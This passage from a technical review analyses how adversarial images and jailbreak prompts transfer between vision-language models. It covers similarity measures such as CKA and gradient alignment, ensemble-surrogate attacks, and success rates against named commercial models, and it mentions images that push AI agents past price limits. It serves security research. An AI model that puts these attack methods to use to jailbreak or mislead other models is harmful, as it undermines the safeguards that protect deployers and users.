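where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy. The rotated copy points in a random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. The squares of all $H$ coordinates add up to 1, which means that each square averages $1/H$. The average of $R$ itself is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's score the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, its average size is about

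$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

or 0.025 for 1,024 features and 0.012 for 4,096. Large exceptions are very rare. With 4,096 features, the chance that even a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below one in 300 million.

### Tests on classifiers, language models and VLMs

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. They computed one perturbation to make 20 images of one class look like another class, and added it either to the pixels or to a layer's output. Pixel perturbations did about as well on new networks as on the ones used to make them, or slightly worse. Layer perturbations did much worse on new networks, although those added at the first layer transferred somewhat. But the pixel changes may have been large, because the smallest budget was 0.25, which would be about 64/255 if pixel values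 ran from 0 to 1.

The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are learned vectors fed into a model in place of word vectors. Eighty such vectors were optimized to make one model comply with harmful requests, then fed to other models of the same width. The attack rarely transferred between independently developed models, but it transferred consistently between 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets for up to 800 steps.

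They then measured how similar the models' features were on 100 text samples. Cosine similarity compares the two models' vectors for the same text, coordinate by coordinate. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each model arranges all the texts relative to one another.

| Pairs of models | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned versions of one Llama model | above 0.9 | above 0.99 | strong |
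| Independently developed models | below 0.05 | from about 0.4 to 0.99 | little |

The cosine separates the two groups perfectly. The independent models' values are close to those of random vectors, which typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude when they have 4,096 coordinates. But knowing which models came from the same Llama checkpoint would separate the groups just as well. Showing that the cosine helps predict transfer beyond lineage would require intermediate pairs, such as models with a common ancestor but a cosine of 0.5. The versions of Qwen2-VL with fine-tuned encoders would be another useful test, because ordinary adversarial images all failed on them even though their features on normal photographs may have changed very little.

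Gupta and colleagues also compared VLMs, using 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Right after the connector, the cosine similarity between features was low for every pair of VLMs. By the last layer of the language backbone, it was high again for those built on the same language model. This fits their view that the connector blocks the transfer of jailbreak images. The CKA results fit less well, because CKA was already high after the connector for some groups of models and nearly perfect in the last layer for every pair, including pairs between which jailbreak images had failed to transfer.

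### An adversarial image is also a change to the input

Gupta and colleagues use their theory to explain why jailbreak images don't transfer, but their theorem predicts this failure only if an image counts as a change to the features. An attacker who submits an image changes the input, and input changes transfer perfectly in their two-network model.

They defend that reading by treating text as a VLM's real input and an image as something that acts on the model from inside, "akin to a Neuralink implant in a human brain". This comparison has some basis because visual tokens enter the language backbone as vectors that need not match any word. But ordinary photographs enter the same way, and VLMs with separately trained connectors still describe them similarly. The theorem's two networks agree on every input, whereas training makes two VLMs agree mainly on images like those they have seen. Disagreement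 on unusual images would explain the failed jailbreaks without the need to distinguish input attacks from feature attacks.

Embedding attacks show the problem most clearly, because the attacker chooses a change in the features but has to produce it through the pixels. Suppose the victim's features are a rotated copy of the surrogate's for all images, so that $\phi_V(x)=Q\,\phi_S(x)$. Rotation preserves angles, and therefore

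$$\cos\big(\phi_V(x+\delta),\phi_V(x)\big)=\cos\big(\phi_S(x+\delta),\phi_S(x)\big).$$

The perturbation $\delta$ turns both encoders' features by exactly the same angle, however strange the rotation is. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, prove a similar result for simple classifiers. If an encoder matrix $W$ turns the input into features and $n$ is the direction from one class to another, the most efficient change to the input is proportional to $W^\top n$. Rotating all the features replaces $W$ with $QW$ and $n$ with $Qn$, and

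$$(QW)^\top(Qn)=W^\top Q^\top Q\,n=W^\top n .$$

Both classifiers therefore have the same best attack, so a difference in coordinates alone can't explain why images made on CLIP fail against other encoders. Those encoders must respond differently to the altered pixels.

The results for identical encoders also count against treating every adversarial image as a feature attack. If every image were one, embedding attacks should fail to transfer between VLMs that share an encoder, because these models' features are dissimilar after the connector. Yet the attacks ruin their captions. Gupta and colleagues suggest that universal jailbreak images may be especially brittle, which would make them more like feature attacks than other adversarial images are. That could be true, but a theory that classifies images by whether they transfer can't also predict whether they will. Their argument is strongest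 for soft prompts and visual tokens, which someone can copy unchanged from one model to another.

### Why CKA can be high when attacks fail

CKA starts from the features that two encoders give for the same $n$ images. Let the rows of $X$ and $Y$ hold these features. The tables $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then contain the dot product of every pair of images. Subtracting each feature's average first gives the centred versions $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, and

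$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde K)\,\operatorname{tr}(\tilde L\tilde L)}} .$$

A CKA score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the encoders arrange the sample images in the same pattern, apart from rotation and overall scale. Yang and colleagues use CKA for their large collection of vision encoders because it compares this pattern rather than the raw coordinates, so it works even when two encoders produce vectors of different lengths.

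CKA is useless for predicting the transfer of soft prompts because rotating the features leaves $XX^\top$, and therefore CKA, unchanged. Gupta and colleagues' two networks have a CKA of exactly 1 under a random rotation, but only about 1% of a feature attack's effect carries over at a width of 4,096. The cosine would detect that difference. For adversarial images, however, rotation doesn't matter, so a low cosine may be a false alarm.

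CKA has a more serious weakness for images, which is that it depends mostly on the features that vary most across the sample. Suppose two encoders share one feature with a variance of 10, and each also has a private feature with a variance of 1. For a large sample,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10^2}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+1^2}}=\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.99 .$$

An attack that relies on a feature only the surrogate has does not change the victim's features, even if the similarity score is high. FARE is probably close to this case, since it should have a high CKA with CLIP on clean images, but adversarial images made using CLIP hardly affect it.

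Real encoders do seem to agree more on their strongest features than on their weakest. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of features varies most. If $U$ and $V$ hold the first $k$ components of two encoders' features for the same images, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|U^\top V\|_F^2 ,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across eight public encoders trained on captions, including versions of SigLIP, MetaCLIP and DFN, the ten leading components overlap by 0.60 on average over 1,000 images. The ten weakest overlap by only 0.12, and random directions by about 0.01. An attack that moves an image along the leading components should therefore have a better chance of affecting other encoders. But these averages cover all pairs together, so they can't show whether the pairs with the most overlap also have the most transfer. Even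 the leading components describe how encoders arrange unaltered images, and an attacker may be able to move one encoder's features along them without moving another's.

Small samples can also inflate CKA. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that completely unrelated features get a positive score, which grows with the ratio of features to samples. For random features with $d$ independent dimensions and $n$ samples, the score comes out near

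$$\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

Gupta and colleagues used 100 samples, and many of their models have 4,096 features. Unrelated random features of that size would score about $4096/4196\approx 0.98$. Real features vary along far fewer independent directions, which lowers this baseline, but a raw score of 0.99 from 100 samples is still weak evidence of similarity. Their printed formula also omits centring. If two models each give nearly the same vector for every image, their uncentred score is close to 1 even if they distinguish the images in completely different ways. This could explain some of the perfect scores in the last layer.

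Gröger and colleagues correct for the baseline by shuffling one model's images many times and recomputing the score each time, which gives the range of scores that arise by chance. They then rescale the original score so that the top of this range becomes zero. For example, if the top of the range were 0.98, an observed score of 0.99 would become $(0.99-0.98)/(1-0.98)=0.5$. The correction removes the bias from width, but the corrected score is still computed only from unaltered images.

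### Comparing gradients

A more direct measure compares how the two models respond to changes in the pixels. Let $g_S$ and $g_V$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to the image raises each loss fastest. If the attacker may use a perturbation of total length $\epsilon$, the best small step on the surrogate is $\delta=\epsilon\,g_S/\|g_S\|$. It raises the victim's loss by roughly

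$$g_V^\top\delta=\epsilon\,\|g_V\|\cos(g_S,g_V).$$

The cosine in this formula is the gradient alignment. It doesn't depend on either model's internal coordinates, because both gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels.

The length of the victim's gradient also matters. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1, the alignment is 0.05, and the victim gives a wrong answer once its loss rises by 1. With a gradient of length 40, the loss rises by 2 and the attack succeeds. With a gradient of length 10, the loss rises by only 0.5 and the attack fails. An alignment of 0.05 is about 19 times the typical size for two random directions among the 150,528 colour values of a 224-pixel image.

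The formula also suggests why transfer can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. The alignment is the same in both directions, but the gradient length depends on which model is the victim. Adversarial fine-tuning makes an encoder less sensitive to small changes, so the victim's gradient is short for an attack from CLIP to FARE and long for one from FARE to CLIP. CKA also has the same value in both directions, and no such measure can account for the asymmetry without extra information about the victim.

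Measuring gradient alignment requires the weights of both models, so a developer can check its own model against public surrogates, but an outsider can't check a closed one. Gradient alignment also describes only the first small step of an attack, while real attacks take many steps and the gradients may change along the way. Other proposed predictors are even less direct. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the image regions that models attend to, but it didn't explain which surrogate worked best. Gupta and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues (2021), who connect adversarial transfer with knowledge transfer, which is how well one model's learned features serve another task. That connection may not hold for every pair of encoders, because two encoders can both be useful for a task and have different weak points.

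### Similarity and transfer in image classifiers

In very small networks, a measure of similarity can predict transfer well. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to compress evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions than classes, such as seven classes into two dimensions. The classes then have to share directions, so an attack on one class can exploit its overlap with others. They compared 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of training data. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. Weak correlations between inputs raised transfer to 33%. Strong correlations made all the networks arrange the classes in nearly the same way and raised transfer to 98%.

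Stevinson and colleagues measure similarity by comparing the angles between class directions. Rotation doesn't change these angles, so the measure is closer to CKA than to the cosine of raw features. It works in their small networks because these are so simple that the angles almost completely determine how they respond to a change in the input. A vision encoder has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the features, so similar angles between the features of photographs don't imply similar responses to perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues also found consistent patterns in larger image classifiers trained from different seeds, but their evidence that attacks transfer better between more similar networks comes from the small ones.

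Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a correlation between similarity and transfer among 20 standard convolutional classifiers and 14 attack settings. They averaged CKA over many pairs of layers, then over only those at similar depths. Neither score correlated consistently with transfer. For instance, SqueezeNet and MNASNet were the most similar pair, with a score of 0.57, but had one of the lowest transfer rates for black-box attacks. The scores for all 190 pairs fell in a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57.

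A decision tree seemed to do far better for targeted black-box attacks, which use only a network's outputs. It predicted the transfer rate to within one percentage point for 96% of the test pairs, compared with about 23% for always guessing the average rate. For white-box attacks, which use the weights, the tree did worse than guessing the average.

Similarity probably contributed little to the successful predictions. The tree was also given the number of layers in each network, which is almost enough to identify the network. Klause and Bunzel split the pairs at random, so nearly every network in the test pairs had also appeared in training pairs. The tree could have learned, for example, that attacks on AlexNet usually succeed at a certain rate. To test whether it works for new networks, they would have had to hold out entire networks, but holding out four of the 20 would leave only 12 ordered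 pairs in which both networks are new.

Attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on the network they were made for, but several kinds of attack succeeded 92–94% of the time on other networks. Adversarial images should rarely work better on a network they weren't optimized for, so something unrelated to the attacks may have caused many of the errors.

Klause and Bunzel found clearer patterns in the size and complexity of individual networks. Attacks generated on small, simple networks tended to transfer better, and large, complex networks tended to be easier to attack. *On the Trade-Off* tested the surrogate's own robustness, using 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers.

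*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports correlations between robustness and transfer that range from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and concludes that robustness doesn't predict transfer. A correlation of 0.5 across dozens of models wouldn't be negligible, so the relationship may be inconsistent rather than absent. The study also compared defended models only with each other, so its result is compatible with earlier evidence that adversarially trained surrogates work better than ordinary ones.

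### Similarity and transfer in language models

The largest recent tests use text jailbreaks and language models without vision, so they are only indirect evidence about images. But they cover many more pairs of modern models.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours by their features in each model, and calculated how many of these neighbours the two models had in common. They measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

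No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. High similarity therefore seems to signal a risk of transfer, though the risk can exist without it. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, Angell and colleagues chose the layer for comparing features because it predicted transfer best, so they selected and tested the measure on the same data.

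They also tried to increase similarity directly. In three cases, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, but not its answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks. This made the two models' features more similar, and jailbreaks made on the imitator then worked better on the original. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but imitation changes much more than the arrangement of nearest neighbours, including the model's reply style.

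Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a less reassuring pattern with optimized text suffixes. They correlated four similarity measures with transfer across pairs drawn from 13 models:

| Measure, on harmful prompts | Pairs within a family | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.91 | −0.34 |
| Share of one model's variation that the other predicts linearly | 0.72 | −0.51 |
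| Agreement on which prompts are far apart | 0.74 | −0.69 |
| Agreement on how separate harmful and harmless prompts are | 0.57 | −0.30 |

Within families, attacks transferred better between more similar models. Between families, all four correlations were negative, so choosing the most similar surrogate from another family would on average have led to less transfer. Wertheizer and colleagues left out models they considered outliers, which may have made the pattern look more consistent.

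The negative correlations may arise partly because transfer depends so much on the victim model. Suffixes from the same 20 models succeeded 36.6% of the time on Mistral-7B and 2.5% on Llama-3-8B, and a similarity score has to explain the variation that remains after differences this large. Even for a single victim, shared lineage did not reliably predict transfer. Suffixes made on Zephyr-7B and NeuralChat-7B, both built on a Mistral base model, succeeded on Mistral-7B 45% and 30% of the time, while those from the unrelated Qwen-1.5-7B succeeded 47% of the time.

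Wertheizer and colleagues then trained a small add-on as a defence, to lower the CKA between a model's features for harmful prompts and another model's. This cut transfer to Mistral-7B from 36% to about 1%. But the training also pushed the features towards refusal, and it weakened most attacks made directly on the defended model. Lowering CKA alone also stopped attacks, but at full strength it damaged the model's answers to harmless requests. The results therefore don't show that lower similarity protected the models.

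### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even across architectures and between images and text. If this is right, it would matter less and less which encoder a victim uses. Gupta and colleagues point out that one feature-space attack might then eventually work on many models.

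Gröger and colleagues retested the hypothesis on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Without their correction, CKA between the vision and language models rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86. After the correction, the correlation fell to 0.45 and the upward trend disappeared. Agreement on nearest neighbours still correlated with ability at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or on exact distances, and call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

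Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute part of that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all pairs of layers and corrected that maximum. Shi and colleagues show that this step can itself remove the growth in CKA, and they consider the question of global convergence still open.

Neither version of the hypothesis, as tested, implies that adversarial images will transfer. The tests compare features of ordinary images and texts, and two encoders can both place a photograph of a dog near other dogs while responding to different invisible patterns in it. A stronger version would imply transfer, because if two encoders' features were identical up to a rotation for every image, including altered ones, an embedding attack on one would turn the other's features by the same angle. The poor transfer from CLIP to most other encoders shows that the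 encoders tested so far are far from matching this closely.

### Testing a measure on new models

No published study seems to have shown that any of these measures predicts the transfer of adversarial images between VLMs it wasn't fitted on. Yang and colleagues' collection of 70 encoders would suit such a test. They already describe each encoder by its CKA with a set of reference encoders, so a predictor fitted on some encoders can be applied to a new one, though their aim is to evaluate encoders rather than attacks. The collection gives 4,830 ordered surrogate-victim pairs. Holding out 14 encoders would leave 182 pairs in which both the surrogate and the victim are new, and holding out whole families would be a harder test. The measure would have to beat both a simple rule based on shared weights and a rule that predicts each victim's average vulnerability.

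Even a good measure of similarity between two models would be of little use for predicting whether a single image transfers. Nakkiran's ordinary attacks often transferred between networks, but the modified attacks almost never transferred between the same networks. Any score computed from the networks alone would have predicted the same result for both. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem for text by also measuring how strongly each jailbreak works on the surrogate, and a similar measure might help with images.

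*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) proposes that organizations test a new model's security by attacking it from several surrogates, including at least one with high CKA to it and at least one with low CKA. It gives no evidence that CKA identifies the most dangerous surrogates. Including dissimilar surrogates is still sensible, because Angell and colleagues found strong transfer between some models that scored low on their similarity measure.

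## Attacks that cross encoder families and reach closed models

Adversarial images made with plain CLIP mostly failed to disrupt the captions of VLMs with other encoders, but nearly all of those attacks used a single surrogate. Optimizing an image against several encoders at once works much better, even on commercial models whose encoders are secret. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that embedding attacks rarely transfer between encoder families.

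### Why several surrogates can succeed where each one fails

Suppose each encoder's gradient has a part $c$ that all encoders share and a private part $p_i$ at right angles to everything else. An attacker who averages the gradients of $m$ surrogates keeps $c$ in full, while the private parts partly cancel. The alignment of the averaged gradient with that of an unseen encoder is then

$$\cos=\frac{\|c\|^2}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|p\|^2/m}\;\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|p\|^2}} .$$

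If the shared part makes up 5% of each gradient's squared length, the alignment is 0.05 with one surrogate, 0.09 with four, 0.15 with 16 and 0.20 with 64. It cannot exceed 0.22, however many surrogates are used. An attack that needs an alignment of 0.08 would therefore fail with any one surrogate but work with four.

Averaging also keeps components that only the surrogates share. Suppose another 20% of the squared length is common to CLIP encoders alone. A very large ensemble of CLIP encoders would then have an alignment of 0.50 with a new CLIP encoder but only 0.10 with an encoder from another family. So when an all-CLIP ensemble fools a closed model, the attack may be exploiting weaknesses common to all encoders or only to CLIP encoders.

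### Universal perturbations from up to 64 encoders

Huang and colleagues' X-Transfer attack adds the same perturbation to every image. The attack was untargeted, with a budget of 12/255, and used a few encoders at a time from a pool of 16, 32 or 64. They then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool: five OpenAI CLIP models, a SigLIP, an EVA-CLIP, a MetaCLIP and a CLIPA, which is a CLIP model trained on shortened inputs. They measured success as the share of its clean score that a model loses, so mistakes on clean images don't count. The table shows averages over the nine encoders.

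| Encoders in the pool | Classification, eight datasets | ImageNet only | Ranking a correct caption first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 31.2% | 42.3% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 63.4% | 71.8% |

The best earlier universal attack averaged 51.6% on classification. Most of X-Transfer's improvement over that attack seems to come from the size of the encoder pool. Choosing at random from the 16 encoders, instead of by X-Transfer's own rule, still gave 66.9%.

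It is less clear how far these perturbations crossed families. None of the nine victims was in a pool, but close relatives of some were. The largest pool included a bigger SigLIP encoder trained on the same WebLI images as the SigLIP victim, seven MetaCLIP encoders, two CLIPA encoders trained on the CLIPA victim's dataset, and an EVA-CLIP encoder whose name differs from the EVA-CLIP victim's only by the word "plus". The five OpenAI models are a better test because the pools contained no OpenAI weights, but they also learned to match images with captions, as the surrogates did. X-Transfer therefore shows that attacks transfer between separately trained encoders that learned from images and captions. It doesn't test victims like DINOv2, which learned without text.

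Huang and colleagues also tried the perturbations on four VLMs:

| Victim | Encoder | Caption score lost, 1 surrogate | Pool of 16 | Pool of 64 | Question-answering accuracy lost, pool of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.1% | 39.6% | 53.3% | 28.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 9.4% | 21.0% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (version 2) | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 12.3% | 23.2% | 28.6% | 17.6% |
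| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14 | 18.9% | 44.8% | 64.1% | 53.7% |

Larger pools helped against both kinds of encoder, but the encoder poorly predicts how much of its caption score each model lost. BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same encoder, yet BLIP-2 lost more than twice as much. Image size could be part of the reason, because the researchers had to enlarge the 224-pixel-wide perturbation to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4.

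A targeted version pulls every image towards one chosen sentence. In the classification test, that sentence scored higher than every real class name for 80.4% of images on average. The VLMs' captions matched it much less closely. With the largest pool, they scored only 11 to 18 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in phrases of up to four words. Huang and colleagues describe this as a close match, which seems overstated.

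### Results on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders as surrogates to attack three commercial models. They varied the input during optimization so that the perturbation had to work on altered copies of the image. The table gives the percentage of captions that a judge model rejected as descriptions of the original photograph.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
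|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one surrogate | 16.6% | 12.4% | – |
| Attack-Bard, three surrogates | 45.7% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| Cui and colleagues (2024), three surrogates | 52.0% | 45.6% | 59.0% |
| VT-Attack, three surrogates | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three surrogates | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |

The single-surrogate figures are for a budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues don't restate the budget for the three-surrogate attacks, but a larger budget alone is unlikely to explain the jump to 80%, because doubling it to 16/255 raised the single-surrogate figures to at most about 20%. They added the extra surrogates and the varied inputs at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

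Captioning results may understate how well attacks made on a single surrogate transfer. On CIFAR-10 classification, where errors can be counted without a judge, images made on CLIP ViT-L/14 alone raised GPT-4o's error rate from 2.2% to 32.0% and Gemini's from 8.0% to 31.8%.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest victim models. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, is targeted, meaning that it tries to make the victim describe a second image that the attacker chose. It averages gradients over many crops of the picture, for much the same reason that other attacks average over encoders. The surrogates were four CLIP encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, and the budget was 16/255. In the table, "Judged" means that a language model found the victim's description similar enough to the target, and "All keywords"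 means that the description contained every keyword people had chosen for the target.

| Victim | One CLIP encoder (AttackVLM), judged | Four CLIP encoders, judged | Four CLIP encoders, all keywords | With InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 added, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0–2% | 60% | 20% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1–3% | 61% | 16% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2–4% | 76% | 18% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1–2% | 97% | 48% | 99% |
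| Grok 4.7 | 1–5% | 98% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1–2% | 95% | 35% | 99% |

These figures come from 100 pairs of images. On 1,000 pairs, the four CLIP encoders gave 52–61% on the GPT-6 models, 88% on Gemini and 97% on Grok.

Using several surrogates isn't enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues also ran SGHA-Attack with three CLIP encoders as surrogates and the same budget and number of steps, and it succeeded 1–4% of the time on these six models. The comparison with AttackVLM therefore reflects both the number of surrogates and a much better method.

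In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) build their attack with three CLIP surrogates. They filter out the fine detail in each gradient, on the theory that it is specific to the surrogate. Their attack beat M-Attack-V2 by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6. It also did best on five of six open models, a group that includes models with SigLIP encoders and with Apple's AIMv2.

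### Three possible explanations

Closed models may be vulnerable because their encoders are related to CLIP. In that case, replacing CLIP with surrogates trained without captions should make the attack fail. If ensembles instead find weaknesses common to most encoders, the surrogates' family should matter much less. The attacks may also look more effective than they are because the perturbations are large and the judges are lenient. Weak attacks with the same perturbation budget and judge should then appear to succeed too.

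AttackVLM and SGHA-Attack scored between 0% and 5% with the full pixel budget of 16/255 and the same judge as M-Attack-V2. So the judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success, and changing pixels by 16/255 isn't enough on its own. In Zhang and colleagues' study, compressing the single-surrogate images as JPEGs cut the success rate to 8.4% on GPT-4o and 8.8% on Gemini, so their judge probably rejects fewer than 10% of these models' normal captions.

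Success rates depend on how the attacks are scored. Zhao and colleagues count a success when the judge's similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes 0.3, whereas Yuan and colleagues require more than 0.5. Requiring every keyword to match cuts the rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 97% to 48%, and on GPT-6.1 Sol from 61% to 16%. Single-encoder attacks scored almost zero on this strict measure, so the remaining successes are real transfer, but many of the successes under looser scoring only partly match the target.

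The budget matters as well:

| M-Attack-V2 budget | GPT-6 models | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13–20% | 20% | 57% |
| 8/255 | 44–51% | 69% | 98% |
| 16/255 | 58–68% | 94% | 100% |

At 16/255 the changes are sometimes visible. People who were told to look for them spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255 they spotted 27%, and about half of the images still fooled the GPT-6 models. Large budgets and lenient scoring inflate the headline success rates, but they don't explain the transfer itself.

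**CLIP relatives or common weaknesses.** The best evidence on this question comes from tests in which Zhao and colleagues changed the surrogates and kept the attack the same. The victims were older commercial models:

| Surrogates | Patch size | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 pixels | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 14 pixels | 94% | 92% | 6% |
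| Two CLIP encoders | 16 pixels | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 pixels | 79% | 59% | 70% |
| Three CLIP encoders and one DINOv2 | 16, 32 and 14 pixels | 98% | 96% | 63% |
| Four CLIP encoders | 14, 16 and 32 pixels | 99% | 97% | 67% |

Attacks built on two DINOv2 encoders and no CLIP encoder fooled GPT-4o 91% of the time. On the strict keyword measure they reached 15%, within the 13–24% range of the three CLIP pairs. The last two rows differ only in whether the fourth encoder is a CLIP or a DINOv2, and their results are within 4 points of each other. These results are hard to explain if GPT-4o and Gemini are vulnerable only because their encoders resemble CLIP.

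Patch size mattered more than encoder family here. The CLIP and DINOv2 pairs with 14-pixel patches gave a similar pattern across the three models, while CLIP pairs with different patch sizes gave very different ones. Patch size isn't usually considered as a predictor of transfer, and most comparisons between encoder families don't control for it.

The result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 was the worst surrogate against LLaVA, with success rates of at most 20%. Those attacks used one DINOv2 encoder, half the budget and objectives partly designed for CLIP, so a weaker attack could explain the difference.

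Encoder family still affects how well attacks transfer. Zhao and colleagues scored how well attacks on one encoder carried over to the embeddings of another. Attacks made on other CLIP encoders averaged 0.40 against OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, while those made on DINOv2 encoders averaged 0.27. Against DINOv2-B, attacks made on other DINOv2 encoders averaged 0.39 and those made on CLIP encoders 0.18. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which uses altered images to get AI agents past price limits, found a similar pattern in a small probe. Its attack succeeded 82% of the time on CLIP ViT-L/14, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT, though the paper describes these rounded figures as preliminary. A shared family seems to make an attack easier, but a strong enough attack can work across families.

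Adding InternVL3-1B and DINOv2 to the four CLIP encoders raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points, which would also fit with shared weaknesses. But the gain could come from using six models instead of four. Differences of 10 points could also easily be noise, since Zhao and colleagues report both 58% and 76% for what appears to be the same attack on GPT-6 Luna.

It is unclear what the common weaknesses are. Some perturbations may work partly as faint pictures. Zhao and colleagues saw clearer shapes from the target image in their successful attacks, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes zoomed in on a suspicious area and described the target anyway. Huang and colleagues' universal perturbations also became easier for people to make out as the pool grew and the attack improved. But what people see in these perturbations doesn't always match the encoder's output. Many looked like buildings to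 the researchers, but CLIP associated them with cheese.

### Why success doesn't reveal a closed model's encoder

Developers of closed models have published almost nothing about their encoders, so it is tempting to infer them from the attacks that work. How far a success should change someone's mind depends on how often the attack also works on unrelated encoders:

$$\frac{P(\text{related}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{unrelated}\mid\text{success})}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{related})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{unrelated})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{related})}{P(\text{unrelated})} .$$

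As attacks get better at crossing encoder families, their success becomes weaker evidence about which encoder a closed model uses. Suppose an ensemble attack works on 95% of models with a CLIP-related encoder and 90% of the others. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a closed model's encoder is related to CLIP should raise that to only 51% after the attack succeeds.

Even precise success rates are not enough to identify which models share an encoder, because the rates depend on much more than the encoder. In Huang and colleagues' test, MiniGPT-4 lost 28.6% of its caption score, LLaVA 29.6% and BLIP-2 64.1%. MiniGPT-4's loss was close to LLaVA's, although MiniGPT-4 shares its encoder with BLIP-2.

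Comparing several surrogates gives more information but can also mislead. Claude 3.7 was far more vulnerable to attacks made with a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches than to attacks made with any other pair. This might be because its own encoder uses patches of that size. It might also be because the model receives resized images in which only coarse patterns survive, and encoders with large patches may produce coarser patterns. Testing attacks from the same surrogates on open models with known patch sizes and resizing would help separate these explanations, but the result would still concern patch size and not the origin of the weights.

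A failed attack is equally weak evidence about a model's encoder. Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. At its stronger setting, the defence cut M-Attack-V2's success from 99% to 7% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the models' encoders were unchanged. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 96–100% of images with GPT-5 but only around 60–70% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have changed the encoder, the image processing or the training of the whole model. On Claude, success rose from 67% for Claude 3.7 to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Neither change shows whose encoder is closer to CLIP.

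### Choosing a public, modified or private encoder

An unmodified public encoder is the riskiest choice because an attacker can download an exact copy. A simple embedding attack on such a copy ruined LLaVA's captions at a perturbation budget of 4/255. At the same budget, M-Attack-V2 succeeded at most 20% of the time on the GPT-6 models, although it had the harder task of making them produce a chosen description.

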